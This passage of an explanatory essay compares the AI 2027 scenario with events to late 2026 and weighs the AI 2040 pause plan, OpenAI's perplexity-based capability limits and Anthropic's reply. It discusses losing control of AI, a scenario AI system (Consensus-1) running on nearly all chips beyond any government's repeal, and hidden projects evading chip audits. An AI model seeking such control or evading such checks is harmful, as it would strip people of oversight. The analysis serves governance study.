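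In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true but specific ones are more useful to think through. A story with many turning points is very unlikely to come true in full, even if each is plausible. The two endings show that one account of growth is compatible with very different rulers, but they can't be evidence that control is separate from capability, because the authors chose how the committee voted. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* is more systematic, since it varies the speed of progress and the concentration of AI development separately and gives each of its five scenarios two endings.

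The AI 2027 authors have since moved their dates later. When they published, 2027 was the most likely year in their forecast, but their median dates were later, and Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030. In July 2025 they moved their model's median a year and a half later. In December 2025 they replaced a graph of AI's progress because they had made a mistake in generating the original curve. AI 2040 puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing, compared with December 2027 in AI 2027.

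Events up to late 2026 match the growth in the story better than they match its account of who has the best AI:

| | *AI 2027* | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress multiplier at a leading lab | 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 | About 3 at Anthropic |
| American rivals | 3–9 months behind | Three developers nearly level on public models |
| China's lag | About 6 months in mid-2026 | 3–12 months in most estimates |
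| Leading company's revenue | $35 billion in 2026 | Anthropic's reached $65 billion a year by the end of July |
| Chinese AI companies | The government starts merging their research in mid-2026 | Still separate competitors |
| Theft of the best model | February 2027 | No publicly confirmed case |

The multiplier for Anthropic comes from applying the scenario's arithmetic to METR's estimate of a doubled pace. METR's range gives multipliers between 1.6 and 5. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's earlier pace already included a little help from AI.

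Government pressure came earlier than in *AI 2027* and for a different reason. In the scenario, the White House makes plans in August 2027 to use the Defense Production Act to strengthen the leading lab against China. In reality, the government threatened to use the act in February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over restrictions on the company's models. *AI 2027* based its forecast for 2025 and 2026 mostly on extending existing trends, so its success so far is weak evidence for the more speculative events it describes in 2027 and after.

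### AI 2040: choosing the outcome by agreement

In its *AI 2040* announcement, the AI Futures Project calls the scenario "Plan A" and describes it as what the group thinks should happen, not what it thinks will happen.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which the United States and China, and then everyone else, declare where their AI chips are. They stop all new training, probably by checking that the chips only run existing models. After long negotiations, they resume training under "Total Research Transparency", which requires the leading companies to publish their algorithms. No company could then get far ahead through secret discoveries, although one with more chips would still have an advantage.

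This slower path would still bring rapid change. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the economy would still roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. The extra decade would go towards learning to control AI and spreading its power widely.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes audited data centres, called whitesites, that would hold 98.5% of China's chips. If the hidden 1.5% produced research in proportion to its size, ten years of secret work would achieve only what all of China's chips could do in about eight weeks. But a hidden project might find more efficient methods, and the risk that it succeeds grows the longer a pause lasts. Resuming research in the open helps because a secret project then has to progress faster than everyone else with far fewer chips, whereas during a pause it gains ground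 by making any progress at all.

The harder problem for the AI 2040 plan is which country would gain from it. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the plan attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as containment. The Baruch Plan for atomic weapons failed over a similar question, which better inspection does not settle. The AI 2040 plan has a better chance if both governments come to fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other.

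One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the scenario ignores an obvious alternative, that the American government takes over the AI companies. The reader doubted that a government which believed superintelligence was near and dangerous would leave it in private hands. A takeover would make an agreement easier to enforce but would give far more power to whoever ran the government.

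In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave the plan a 5 to 20% chance of adoption and put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even if governments followed it. Lawfare reports that he has already changed his estimate of the chance of adoption.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

AI companies have begun to propose limits of their own. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

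OpenAI's suggested measure is *perplexity*, which is based on how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it for particular tasks:

perplexity = e^L

Here *L*, the loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or fragment that came next. A model that always gives the right word a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a 20% chance has a perplexity of 5. A limit on capability would therefore be a *minimum* perplexity.

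Four days later, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push labs to do more reinforcement learning. These problems are serious because a lab could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

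Anthropic also favours slowing down. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks is a short delay at today's pace, but at its September 2027 pace, OpenBrain would make two years of algorithmic progress in that time.

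Shared limits would make a takeoff more global if everyone obeyed them, because followers could catch up while the leader waited. If only some labs obeyed, the others would overtake them. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

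### When an agreement becomes a singleton

An agreement on AI could itself become a singleton if it could defeat any challenge to its supremacy. A useful test is whether it could stop its strongest member from leaving.

OpenAI's proposal fails this test because it has no means of enforcement. AI 2040 probably fails it too, because a deal that two powers enforce by threatening each other is multipolar, however strict its rules are. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI jointly, but there is no global regulator and each government supervises its own companies. The main deterrent to cheating is that each side could destroy the other's computing power.

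*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026) reportedly called for a global organisation that could pause frontier AI. If that organisation depended on national governments to carry out its orders, a great power could defy it. If it controlled the chips directly and could switch them off anywhere, no country could easily defy it on AI, though countries would still run their own armies and taxes.

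That restriction might soon matter little. If armies and economies come to depend on AI, a body that decides which AIs may run also decides who can fight and whose economies can grow. An agreement that began as arms control could become a singleton without any change to its text. Consensus-1 is the extreme case, because it runs on nearly all the chips and no government can repeal it.

Governments that want to avoid this could keep enforcement under national control, limit the agreement to training new models and require both sides to renew it regularly. But these safeguards make the agreement easier to leave, and a country that expects its rival to leave has a reason to prepare in secret.
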